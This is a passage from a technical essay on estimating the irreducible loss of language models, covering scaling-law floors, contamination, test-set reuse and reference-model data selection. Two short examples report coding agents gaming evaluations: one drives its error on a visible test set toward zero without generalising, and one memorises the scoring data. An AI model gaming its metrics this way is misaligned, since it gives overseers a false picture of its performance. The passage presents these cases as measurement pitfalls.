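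Better optimisation does not remove the ambiguity, as a test with artificial data showed. The test used ten losses, drawn with 2% noise from a curve that has no floor and falls like C^−0.47 at first and like C^−0.33 later. Two fits of a constant plus a single power law had misfits that differed by less than 0.12%, but their predictions of the compute needed for the same loss differed by a factor of 75.

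The search guaranteed that every fit within 1% of the best predicted a loss between 0.12 and 0.24 at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The formula that generated the data gives 0.045 there, far below this range. The true curve becomes less steep at one point, and the fitted formula can imitate this only with a positive constant. A range of near-equal fits therefore shows how loosely the data determine one formula's constants, but it does not account for the formula itself being wrong.

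### A different formula gives a different floor

The standard formula assumes that the benefit of extra parameters is the same however much data the model trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta by estimating slopes directly from the losses of nearby training runs. They found that extra parameters help more when there is more data. To allow for this, they added one exponent to the formula:

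L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the standard formula. On their two main datasets, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. A k below 1 makes the excess decline more slowly at large scales, so the formula can fit the same measurements with a lower floor. They fitted both formulas to several sets of training runs, and the table gives the resulting values of E. The text and tokenizers differ between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

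| Training runs | E, standard formula | E, with extra exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, main dataset | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Farseer, code | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Meta's own runs | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Chinchilla (reconstructed) | 1.91 | 1.85 |

Farseer is a published collection of training runs from another project. For a model with 6.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the two formulas fitted to its main dataset both predict a loss of about 0.8. More than half of that loss is irreducible under the standard formula, but almost none of it is under the formula with the extra exponent.

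Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor of the Farseer data is close to zero. None of the models are large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is constant and how much falls slowly. They also note that E is hard to estimate because changes in the other constants can offset a change in it.

The error bars don't reflect this. They measure how much E varied when different runs were left out of the fit, and range from 0.01 to 0.06 in the table. Yet when Videau and colleagues fitted the standard formula to only Meta's lower-compute runs, E rose from 1.75 to 2.16, with an error bar of 0.02 in both fits.

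The higher value, 2.16, is almost certainly too high to be the floor. The fit that produced it missed the losses of the three largest models by about 15%. The published constants and errors imply that it predicted a loss of nearly 2.4 when the actual loss was about 2.08, which is below 2.16.

Fitting the same formula to the same data can give different floors. Besiroglu and colleagues found 1.82 and Videau and colleagues found 1.91 (last row of the table), both using the standard formula and the same reconstructed measurements. But Videau and colleagues kept the five outliers, used a fitting rule that gives large errors more weight, and left out the largest runs to test predictions on them. The two floors differ by three times the earlier study's standard error.

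Suppose a model has a measured loss of 1.95 nats per token on this text. Its excess over the floor is 0.26 nats with the original Chinchilla floor, 0.13 with the refit, 0.10 with the extra exponent and 0.04 with a floor of 1.91. The largest estimate is more than six times the smallest, although all four come from the same experiments.

Videau and colleagues fitted the rest of the formula without E. They took pairs of runs in which one model was at least as large as the other, had at least as much data and reached a lower loss. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels E, so they could fit the remaining constants to these differences and then calculate E from the losses themselves.

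The method usually improved the standard formula's predictions for larger runs. On the main Farseer dataset, the average error for the largest runs fell from 2.5% to 0.8%, and on Meta's own runs it fell from 5.2% to 3.7%. The paper takes these improvements as a sign that much of the standard formula's error comes from a poorly determined floor. The method made some other predictions worse and did not consistently help the formula with the extra exponent. It also does not determine E, which still depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data.

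### Could the floor be zero?

The Farseer project's formula has nine constants, and both the size and exponent of its data term can change with model size. Depending on the fitted values, the formula's floor can be close to zero. Videau and colleagues found the formula harder to fit, and in most of their tests the extra flexibility did not make it more accurate.

One argument for a floor of zero is that almost every long context occurs only once, so a large enough model could learn which word follows each one.

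The argument fails to distinguish existing text from the source that produced it. A model could memorise a record of a million fair coin flips in the same way, but it would still have only a 50% chance of guessing the next flip correctly.

A floor of exactly zero is also implausible for ordinary text, which contains passwords, lottery numbers and other things chosen at random. A scaling law can't measure how much these add to the average loss.

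### How to report a fitted floor

A fitted floor is most useful as a range. For any one formula, the range should include the floor from every set of constants that fits the data about as well as the best set. Mlodozeniec and Frei's guaranteed search can find the range of predicted losses in minutes for a formula with three constants. For the standard formula, which has five, the guaranteed search still takes too much computation when the limit on misfit is tight. An ordinary search must be used instead, and its range may be too narrow. Mlodozeniec and Frei's ranges also leave out the variation between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

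The formula, the treatment of outliers and the choice of runs should vary as well. If leaving out the smallest models changes E by more than its error bar, the error bar is too small. Subtracting each plausible floor from the measured loss then gives a range for the excess. On the Chinchilla data, a loss of 1.95 nats would have an excess of at least 0.04 to 0.26 nats.

Holding out the largest runs is the best protection against a bad formula. In the open Delphi project, one of the four collections that Mlodozeniec and Frei used, researchers fit their law to 81 small runs and test it on seven larger ones, the largest with almost 300 times as much compute as any run in the fit. A good match within the fitted range is much weaker evidence. On Meta's runs, the standard formula explained 99% of the variation among held-out models of ordinary size but was off by 5% on the largest. Held-out runs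 can also show that an estimated floor is too high, because the true floor cannot be higher than a real model's expected loss on the same text.

Passing this test makes a formula more credible for forecasting the next model, but two formulas can pass equally well and still give different floors. For the largest runs related to the main Farseer dataset, the average error was 2.5% with the standard formula and 2.3% with the extra exponent. The floors from the two formulas were 0.45 and 0.03, respectively.

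## What does loss on unseen data show, and how can it mislead?

Every estimate of excess loss subtracts a floor from a measured loss. The floor is usually more uncertain, but the measured loss can also be wrong. An error of a few hundredths of a nat matters when the excess is only one or two tenths.

If the documents in a held-out test set are independent draws from some source, and the model's developers did not use them in any way, the model's average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on that source, however small the test set is. The estimate applies only to that source. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) point out in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that language models train on old web pages and then process text that people write later, which can have a different distribution.

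### How precise is the average?

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 documents of 500 tokens each. The average loss is 2.50 nats per token, and the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats. The average of n independent values with standard deviation s has a standard error of s/√n. If the losses on all five million tokens were independent, the standard error would be 0.0013 nats.

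That is too small, because a licence agreement is easy to predict from start to finish and a poem is hard from start to finish. Write ρ for the correlation between the losses on two tokens from the same document. The average loss over a document's m tokens then has a variance of

(s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is only 0.026, the document averages have a standard deviation of 0.50 nats. The documents are independent, so the standard error is 0.50/√10,000, or 0.005 nats, almost four times the first figure. A 95% interval extends about 0.01 nats either side of the average. Making the documents ten times as long would reduce the standard error only to 0.0049, while using ten times as many documents would reduce it to 0.0016.

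The *clustered standard error*, which Miller (2024) recommends for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, can be calculated without knowing ρ. Each document gets a total, which is the sum of the differences between its tokens' losses and the overall average loss. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared totals, divided by the total number of tokens. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller got a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when treating the questions as independent.

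### Training loss and held-out loss

A large gap between training loss and held-out loss means the model has overfitted, learning details of its training text that don't help with new text. A gap of zero means no overfitting, but both losses can still be far above the floor. For example, a table of letter frequencies has so few parameters that a million characters determine it almost exactly. Its loss on English is about 4 bits per character on both training text and new text. The online version of Shannon's guessing game gave an upper bound of about 1.4 bits per character on the entropy of English, so roughly 2.6 bits or more of the table's loss is excess.

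A large gap doesn't show a large excess either. A predictor could give equal weight to the true distribution of web pages and a uniform distribution over its million training pages. It would give each training page a probability of at least one in two million, so its training loss would be at most 21 bits per page. It would give each new page at least half its true probability, so its loss on new pages would be at most 1 bit above the floor. If the entropy of a page is 1,400 bits, the gap would be nearly 1,400 bits but the excess would be at most 1.

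### Test text in the training data

If test text has leaked into the training data, which is called *contamination*, held-out loss is no longer unbiased. A model can then recall what came next instead of predicting it, so its loss can fall below the true entropy, as it did for the models that memorised random tokens.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect on a mathematics test. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with as many as 3,162 copies of a test set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. One copy has about 1.4 million tokens, which is 0.2% of the smallest model's training data and 0.02% of the largest's. They fitted a scaling law, with a constant and a power of compute, to the losses on the solutions.

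The fitted floor was 3.594 nats per token with no copies and 0.035 with 316 copies. With one copy, almost all the models had a measured loss below 3.594. That figure comes from only five small models and is probably far above the entropy of the solutions, so a loss below it doesn't prove that a model has gone below the entropy. But 0.035 is almost certainly too low, because a 200-token solution would then have a total loss of 7 nats, as if there were only about 1,100 equally likely ways to write it.

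The contaminated models had not become better at mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them. Training on more fresh text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised it for contaminated ones, because the leaked text became a smaller share of their training data. A test loss that rises while a model trains on fresh text may therefore indicate contamination.

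Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two models. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) compared models trained with and without the books from which a standard speech test takes its sentences. The contaminated models gave the leaked sentences a higher probability but other sentences a lower one, so they would wrongly look like the better predictors if tested only on the leaked sentences.

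Removing exact copies of the test documents is not enough. According to *Merlin* (2026), earlier studies found that near-copies add about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies. They also found that exact duplicates make up 6.7% of C4, a large collection of web text, and 18.6% of a news collection, so a random split can put copies of the same article in both the training and the test data. Suppose 5% of the test documents have a copy in the training data, and that this lowers the model's loss on them from 2.5 to 0.5 nats per token. The average loss then falls by 0.1 nats per token, which is ten times the margin of error in the example above and about two thirds of the excess that the refitted scaling law gives for Chinchilla.

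Whether these repeats count as an error depends on what the developer wants to know. If new pages will copy old ones at the same rate, a good predictor should use that, and the repeats belong in the test. If the copies exist only because a crawler saved the same page twice, they make the loss on new pages look lower than it is. Text matching can't find every repeat that matters, because overlap in meaning also counts. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that capable models learn much the same thing from two documents with the same meaning but different wording.

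### Text written after training

Text written after training ended can't have leaked into the training data, except for older passages that it quotes. Lavreniuk and colleagues used recent news for this reason. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used only those web pages from an August 2026 crawl that mentioned a date between June and August. They warn that this doesn't guarantee when a page was published or that it contains no old text. The end of training can also be hard to date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that it often differs a lot from a model's release date, and that many models have several partial cutoffs.

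The results from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, in nats per byte, show why comparing a model's loss on old and new text can fail to measure contamination.

| Model | C4 test text (2019) | August 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.479 | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.430 | 0.366 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.417 | 0.353 |

All three models came out before August 2026, yet they predict the newer text better. Contamination would make them predict the older text better. The newer pages are probably more predictable, and Thomas and colleagues found that the text in three large web collections became more compressible over the years. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its test of dated puzzles, where a lower score on recent puzzles could mean either that models had seen the old ones or that the new ones are harder.

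The form of the test also matters. *Test of Time* (2025) tested several models on research papers from before and after the models' training cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions with the papers' exact wording, the models mostly did worse on the later papers. They showed no such drop on questions that a language model wrote from the same papers. Log loss depends on the exact wording, so it is probably as sensitive to leaked text as the fill-in-the-blank questions.

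### A different source has a different floor

If the test text comes from a different period or topic than the text the model will process in use, both the floor and the excess can differ. Thomas and colleagues isolated the change in excess over time. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of web text and tested every model on every year. They then subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year from each result. Both losses include the same floor, so it cancels and leaves the difference in excess.

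This difference grew steadily with the number of years between the training and test text, and it grew faster when the test text was the later one. A test on text from the training period is therefore likely to underestimate a model's excess loss on text written after its release. Some of the shift comes from how the pages were collected. In 2017 the crawler began to cover more of the web, and the number of different sites in the collections doubled or tripled.

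Filtering changes the source too. In one experiment from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the filter kept only about 2% of a pool of web text, so a model's loss on the filtered text would be weak evidence of its loss on the other 98%. To see how filtering affects the floor, suppose 2% of the characters on some web pages are in random keys, which have 6 bits per character. On the rest of the text, the floor is 0.70 bits per character and a model's loss is 0.75.

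| Test text | Loss | Floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the keys | 0.855 | 0.806 | 0.049 |
| Without the keys | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.050 |

Filtering out the keys lowers the loss by 0.105 bits, although the model has not changed and its excess is almost the same. Someone who estimated the floor on unfiltered text and measured the loss on filtered text would conclude that the model was better than optimal.

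*Gaperon* (2025) reports that some quality filters worsen contamination by raising the share of leaked test questions in the training data, presumably because test questions look like high-quality text.

### Using the same test set repeatedly

A model is independent of its test set only if nobody has used results on that set to choose or improve it. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 equally good variants and each measured loss has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.005 nats. The variant with the lowest measured loss will look about 0.016 nats better than it is.

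The real effect is usually smaller because the variants' errors are not independent. A test set with too many hard documents makes all the variants look worse together, without changing which one scores best. If the variants' errors differ from each other by only 0.0005 nats, the best scorer of 1,000 will look about 0.0016 nats better than it is.

Error on a small test set can fall sharply without any improvement on new data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could see its average prediction error on six models. Over 34 attempts, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which was kept out of the search, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

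Image recognition is a more encouraging case. Researchers had compared models on the same test images for years before *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new versions of two popular test sets. Accuracy was generally lower on the new images. But as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out, newer models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, even though their developers had the most time to adapt to the old set. The drop therefore probably came from differences between the images rather than overuse of the old ones.

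Research agents can now try far more variants than people could. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on machine learning competitions where choosing an agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain is luck, because the same test scores decided the medals. The simplest protection is a second test set that nobody uses until the model is final.

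### Rare cases

A model can be badly wrong about rare events and still have a good average loss. If its loss is 10 nats too high on one token in 100,000, its average loss rises by 0.0001 nats, a fiftieth of the standard error in the first example. If one document in 20,000 is of some unusual kind, a test set of 10,000 documents has a 61% chance of containing none.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents built systems for processing Quran recitations, and one got a far better score by memorising the data used to calculate it. After the researchers added held-out data and told the agents about it, the memorising stopped and the gap in scores disappeared. The systems still differed in how well they handled rare events, which barely affected the score. A separate test set of rare cases would measure such differences, but it would have its own irreducible loss.

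### Comparing two models

Many of these problems matter less when two models predict the same text. Write L for expected loss, p for the true distribution, and A and B for the two models' predictions. The shared floor cancels, as it did for the older and newer models of web pages:

L(A) − L(B) = KL(p ‖ A) − KL(p ‖ B), averaged over inputs

This difference in excess is also easier to measure precisely than either loss, because a document that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the two losses have standard errors a and b, and the correlation between the models' document losses is r, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

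√(a² + b² − 2rab)

With a and b both 0.005 nats and r = 0.99, this comes to 0.0007 nats. If the models had been tested on separate sets of documents, it would be 0.007 nats, and getting the same precision would take a hundred times as many documents.

In the table of old and new text, GLM-4.5-Base's loss is 0.013 nats per byte lower than DeepSeek-V3-Base's on both kinds of text. Its excess loss is therefore also lower by about 0.013, even though the floor for each kind of text is uncertain by much more than that. The result is slightly approximate because the models' tokenizers divide the text differently and the test may not have scored exactly the same stretch of each document.

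The difference between two models' losses doesn't show how large the improvement is relative to the loss that could still be removed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the floor for C4 between 0.320 and 0.417. DeepSeek's loss would exceed the floor by 13% more than GLM's if the floor were 0.320, and by almost three times as much as GLM's if it were 0.410.

A difference in excess loss also holds only for the kind of text and context length tested. Qwen2.5-72B's loss is 0.062 nats per byte higher than GLM's on C4 but only 0.043 higher on the recent text. Among stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a slightly lower loss than Kimi-K2-Base on the recent text, but Kimi has the lower loss in a test that allows only 512 bytes of context.

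### When models converge on the same loss

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' measurements include a clear case of models with similar losses that are far above the irreducible loss. They tested two groups of models with the same design, one trained on C4 and the other on Dolma, a mixture of web text, books, code and other sources. These are the average losses on the August 2026 text, in nats per byte.

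| Parameters | Trained on C4 | Trained on Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| 372 million | 0.573 | 0.570 |
| 598 million | 0.547 | 0.543 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.510 | 0.505 |

At least 0.283 nats of the smallest models' 0.617-nat loss is excess, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.334 on the same pages. Someone who had only the smallest models might mistake 0.617 for the irreducible loss, since models trained on two different collections reached the same figure. Those models agree because they have the same design and size and similar amounts of training.

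The best models in the test could have a shared limit too. The four lowest losses were 0.366, 0.353, 0.340 and 0.334, and the last drop is about half the size of each of the two before it. The smaller drop might mean that the floor is close, or it might come from a shared limit. The test also gave every model at most 1,024 tokens of each document, and longer contexts could lower the floor.

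## Can a stronger model show which examples are unpredictable?

An average loss hides large differences between examples. On the same web page, the end of a common word may be almost certain, while the next character of a random key is pure chance. To find where a model could still improve, researchers compare its loss on each example with that of a *reference model*, which is stronger or separately trained. They treat the reference model's loss as irreducible.

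### Choosing what to train on

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, used this idea to shorten training. From each batch of candidates, they aimed to pick the example that would most lower the loss on a separate set of data. Training on every candidate to find that example would take far too much computation, but Bayes' rule gives a faster way to find it.

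1. Write D for the data the model has already trained on and S for the separate set. A candidate has an input x and a label y. The best candidate makes log p(S | D, x, y) as large as possible.
2. If the input x without its label carries no information about S, Bayes' rule turns this into log p(S | D) + log p(y | x, D, S) − log p(y | x, D).
3. The first term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice.
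4. The other two terms are log losses with their signs reversed, which leaves

score = loss on the candidate given D − loss on the candidate given D and S

An example therefore helps to predict the separate data exactly as much as the separate data help to predict the example.

Computing this score exactly is impossible for neural networks, so Mindermann and colleagues made three approximations. They trained one network in the ordinary way instead of averaging over all possible networks. They trained the reference on S alone, so they could calculate its losses once and reuse them. They also made the reference small. The resulting method, RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection), scores each example by the current model's loss minus the reference's loss.

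Suppose a photograph of a shirt is labelled "shoe". The reference model gives that label a probability of 0.1%, so its loss is 6.9 nats. If the current model's loss is 6.5, subtracting the reference loss gives a score of −0.4, and the example is skipped. A correctly labelled photograph with a current loss of 2.0 and a reference loss of 0.5 scores 1.5. A photograph that the current model already predicts well has a loss near zero, so it cannot score much above zero. Choosing examples by current loss alone would pick the mislabelled shirt first.

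Each approximation changed which examples ranked highest. On handwritten digits with some wrong labels and duplicates, the researchers compared the rankings with those from a compute-intensive version that retrained five networks after every step. The rank correlation was 0.75 with a single network, 0.63 when the reference model was also kept fixed, and 0.51 when it was also made smaller. Some of the decline arose because the models had selected different training data and diverged.

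The rough version still matched the accuracy of ordinary training in 18 times fewer steps on Clothing-1M, a collection of over a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web. Its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for ordinary training. Each step took more computation, because the method scored ten candidates for every one it used. For one network, it reduced total computation by a factor of 2.7, even counting the training of the reference model.

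Wrong labels made the difference between methods much larger. When Mindermann and colleagues randomised 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary training ended at 85% accuracy and RHO-LOSS at 91%. Always choosing the examples with the highest loss ended at 28%, compared with 90% with clean labels.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025), models trained with RHO-LOSS learned quickly for a few passes through the data and then levelled off below those trained with competing methods. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) used the scores as sampling probabilities, which is not the original procedure, and got worse results than random sampling even on clean data. Training often concentrated on a few high-scoring examples,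 which the network memorised.

### Scoring single tokens

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same subtraction to language models, one token at a time. They first tracked each token's loss while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical web pages. The loss was low throughout for 51% of tokens, fell clearly for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. They think the last group probably has high aleatoric uncertainty. A persistently high loss is weak evidence of this on its own, because a small model can also keep failing on tokens that a larger one would predict easily.

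A reference model first trained on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text. The main model then trained only on the 60% of tokens where its loss exceeded the reference model's by the most (70% for a larger model with 7 billion parameters). The other tokens stayed in the text as context. Average accuracy on nine sets of mathematics and science questions rose from 21.6% with ordinary training to 38.1%, and from 55.8% to 66.2% for the larger model.

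Most of this gain probably did not come from avoiding unpredictable tokens. The reference was trained on text much closer to the test questions than the web pages were, so its scores also favoured tokens relevant to the test. A token could have a high reference loss because it was random or only because it was off topic. Lin and colleagues also tried a reference trained on the same web pages as the main model, which removes most of this closeness to the test. Accuracy then rose by at most 3.3 percentage points.

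In *BLADE*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the mathematics experiment with models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also tested a version that refreshes the reference every 1,000 steps by copying the current model and briefly training the copy on both validation data and selected text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary training | Fixed reference | Refreshed reference |
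|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 16.7 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 33.8 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 43.7 | 52.5 | 54.4 |

Token selection still helped at larger sizes, but it helped much less in general training, where a fixed reference raised TinyLlama's average on eight tests only from 49.7% to 50.7%. Token selection also lengthened the mathematics run with TinyLlama from 315 minutes to 432, even though the run used fewer tokens. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that skipping tokens saves almost no computation because the model must still process the whole text.

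Results are mixed in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for mathematics. Training on all tokens scored 16.7% on the target test, and Rho-1's selection scored 14.7%. But Rho-1's selection preserved general skills better, averaging 44.9% compared with 40.8%. Random selection averaged 45.3% on general skills but scored only 11.3% in mathematics.

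### Predicting what a larger model would know

The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small language model may be equally uncertain after both. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) asked in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* whether the two cases can be told apart from the small model's internal activations.

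They used a large model to label the tokens, in the following way:

1. They ran both models on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so that the large model could not have memorised them.
2. They kept tokens for which the small model's prediction had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits.
3. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled it "aleatoric-like". They left out the tokens in between.
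4. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the small model's activations, to predict the label without access to the large model.

They balanced the two classes, so guessing would be right half the time. They also balanced the preceding tokens, because some of them, such as a full stop, usually make the next token uncertain for any model. The table shows the results for LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, using a probe trained only on Wikipedia. The middle column is the chance that the probe ranks a random pair of tokens, one from each class, in the right order.

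| Test text | Pairs ranked correctly | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 94% | 86% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 88% | 80% |
| Computer code | 82% | 75% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 79% | 71% |

The best cut-off on the small model's own entropy got only 54% of the Wikipedia labels right, so the activations contain much more information about the label than the entropy does. The probe for a smaller pair of models, Pythia with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, transferred less well and got 62% right on code. Leaving out the tokens in between also made the task easier. With every token included and a boundary at 1 bit, accuracy on Wikipedia was about 75% for the LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters.

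Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no large model. They took a copy of the prompt, added one possible answer, and placed it before the original prompt. Then they checked whether the small model repeated that answer. They expected copying to be more common when the model lacked a fact than when many continuations were reasonable. The method ranked about 70% of pairs correctly with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but hardly beat chance with Pythia.

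All these percentages measure agreement with the large model's label, which can be wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the aleatoric-like class includes facts that neither model knows. They tried to use a database to build a test with known answers, with questions that have one answer (who wrote this book?) and reversed questions that have many (name a book by this author). They could not make the set varied enough or get the models to answer as expected.

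### The reference's own excess

Call the model under test the target. As in any comparison of two models on the same fresh data, the shared floor cancels when the reference's expected loss is subtracted from the target's, which leaves

estimated excess = target's excess − reference's excess

Suppose the true floor is 1.0 nats, the reference model's loss is 1.3 and the target model's loss is 1.5. Using the reference's loss as the floor gives an estimated excess of 0.2, but the target's true excess is 0.5. The estimate is too low because it treats the reference's own 0.3 nats of excess as irreducible. If further training lowers the target's loss to 1.3, the estimated excess falls to zero while 0.3 nats of true excess remain. If the loss falls to 1.2, the estimated excess is −0.1, but true excess can't be negative.

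Wang and colleagues saw this happen during training. With a fixed reference, the scores fell towards zero and below as the main model caught up. The run with a refreshed reference ended with higher accuracy, so the low scores did not mean that there was little left to learn.

Apart from sampling error, the estimate is still a lower bound on the target's excess, but contamination can push it above the true value. If the reference had memorised the test text and its loss was 0.6 nats, the estimated excess would be 0.9 nats, almost twice the true value.

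Errors that both models share cancel completely. This example uses three kinds of token, with expected losses in nats. The last is a digit from the middle of a long multiplication. Neither model can calculate it, so both spread their probability evenly over ten digits.

| Next token | Floor | Reference | Target | Estimated excess | True excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random digit | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
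| Fact the reference knows | 0 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Digit of a long product | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The method cannot distinguish the first row from the last. A stronger reference would help only if it could do the multiplication.

### One outcome is a noisy measurement

The formula for the estimated excess applies to expected losses, but each example provides only one outcome. Suppose the next token is A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%. The entropy is 0.325 nats. A perfect predictor loses 0.105 nats when A comes up and 2.303 nats when B does, so its loss is below the entropy nine times out of ten. A reference loss of 2.3 nats on one token could therefore come from a correct forecast followed by an unlikely outcome, or from a forecast that gives ten tokens equal probability.

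Subtracting the reference's loss from the target's cancels some of this noise, because both models are scored on the same outcome. If the target gives A 80%, its excess is 0.037 nats. The standard deviation of its loss is 0.42 nats, and subtracting a perfect reference's loss reduces that to 0.24, which is still more than six times the excess. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Model Steering*, base a theory of reference-guided training on this cancellation. Their bound on the trained model's error depends on the variance of the difference between the two losses instead of the variance of the loss itself.

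Averaging over many tokens of one kind, such as dates or surnames, reduces the noise further but does not remove the bias. Several answers to the same question would also reduce the noise, but ordinary text rarely provides them.

Ahdritz and colleagues avoid the noise by using the entropy of the reference's prediction, which does not depend on what came next. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoid it by using the KL divergence from the reference's prediction to the target's in each context. Both approaches require the reference to have the right confidence. If it assigns 90% to one side of a fair coin, its entropy is 0.325 nats, below the true 0.693. A target that correctly assigns 50% would then appear to have an excess loss of 0.368 nats, when its true excess is zero. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the size of their estimates depends on the choice of reference.

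### Why the ranking can still be useful

If the reference model's excess loss is 0.3 nats on every example, every score is 0.3 too low and the order does not change. Two examples change order only if the reference's excess loss differs between them by more than the target's does. A weak reference can therefore separate mislabelled photographs from useful ones, since a random wrong label is hard for any model to predict. On Clothing-1M, the reference was only 62% accurate, so its loss was almost certainly far above the irreducible loss, but other networks trained using it reached 72% accuracy.

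Choosing training data also requires less than estimating irreducible loss, because it depends on whether the target model can learn an example soon, not on whether a perfect predictor could predict it. Treating a digit of a long product as if it were random does little harm if the target model couldn't learn multiplication from that data anyway. But in an estimate of how close a predictor is to optimal, the same mistake would miss 2.3 nats of excess loss on that digit.

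A better predictor may be worse at selecting training data. *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models* (Udandarao, Parthasarathy et al., 2024) describes the usual worry that examples that are easy for a large reference model may be too hard for a small model to learn, though it reports that larger references can help. In *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (2024), stricter filtering left less data for training the reference and made it a weaker model, but the improvement from using it to select data rose from 0.3% with weak filtering to 2.7% with strong filtering.

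## Does it help to see the same question answered more than once?

Two or more independent outcomes for the same input show how unpredictable the outcome is, so we can estimate the irreducible loss without a model. Comparing a model with a reference model, by contrast, misses any excess loss that the two share.

### What two labels reveal

Suppose annotators give yes-or-no labels, and the label for one item is "yes" with probability p. Two independent labels for that item differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the other way round:

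chance that two labels differ = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The best prediction for the item is p, and its expected squared error is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is half the chance that two annotators disagree. The same holds on average over many items, so if two annotators differ on 20% of items, no predictor can have an expected squared error below 0.10.

Under log loss, a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has an entropy of at least 4p(1 − p) bits, which is twice the chance that two labels for the same item disagree. A 20% disagreement rate therefore means the irreducible loss is at least 0.4 bits. If every item had only one label, the same data would also fit a source whose answers were predetermined, in which case the irreducible loss would be zero.

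The disagreement rate also sets an upper bound on the irreducible loss. For a given rate, average entropy is highest when all items are equally uncertain. At a disagreement rate of 20%, this means the minority answer has a probability of 11.3% on every item, and the entropy is 0.51 bits. Average entropy is lowest, at 0.40 bits, when 40% of items are even choices and the rest are certain. A model with a loss of 0.55 bits would then have an excess loss of between 0.04 and 0.15 bits. With 10,000 items, sampling error in the disagreement rate moves the 0.40-bit lower bound by only about 0.008 bits.

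With more labels per item, researchers can calculate the entropy of each item's label frequencies and average it over items. This plug-in estimate is too low on average, but the bias is only about 0.01 nats for an item with two plausible answers and 50 labels.

### Measuring the excess directly

Two labels can also measure a model's excess without an estimate of the floor. Write the labels y₁ and y₂ as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let q be the model's probability of yes. Because the labels are independent, the expected value of the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) is

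(p − q)(p − q) = (p − q)²

When each item has two independent labels, the average product of the model's errors on them (label minus prediction) equals its excess squared error. Suppose a model predicts 30% for items whose true probability is 10%. Both labels are yes 1% of the time, and the product is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The labels differ 18% of the time, giving −0.21, and both are no 81% of the time, giving 0.09. The average is 0.04, the square of the 20-point error.

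For log loss, the same quantity gives bounds in both directions:

2(p − q)² ≤ excess in nats ≤ (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

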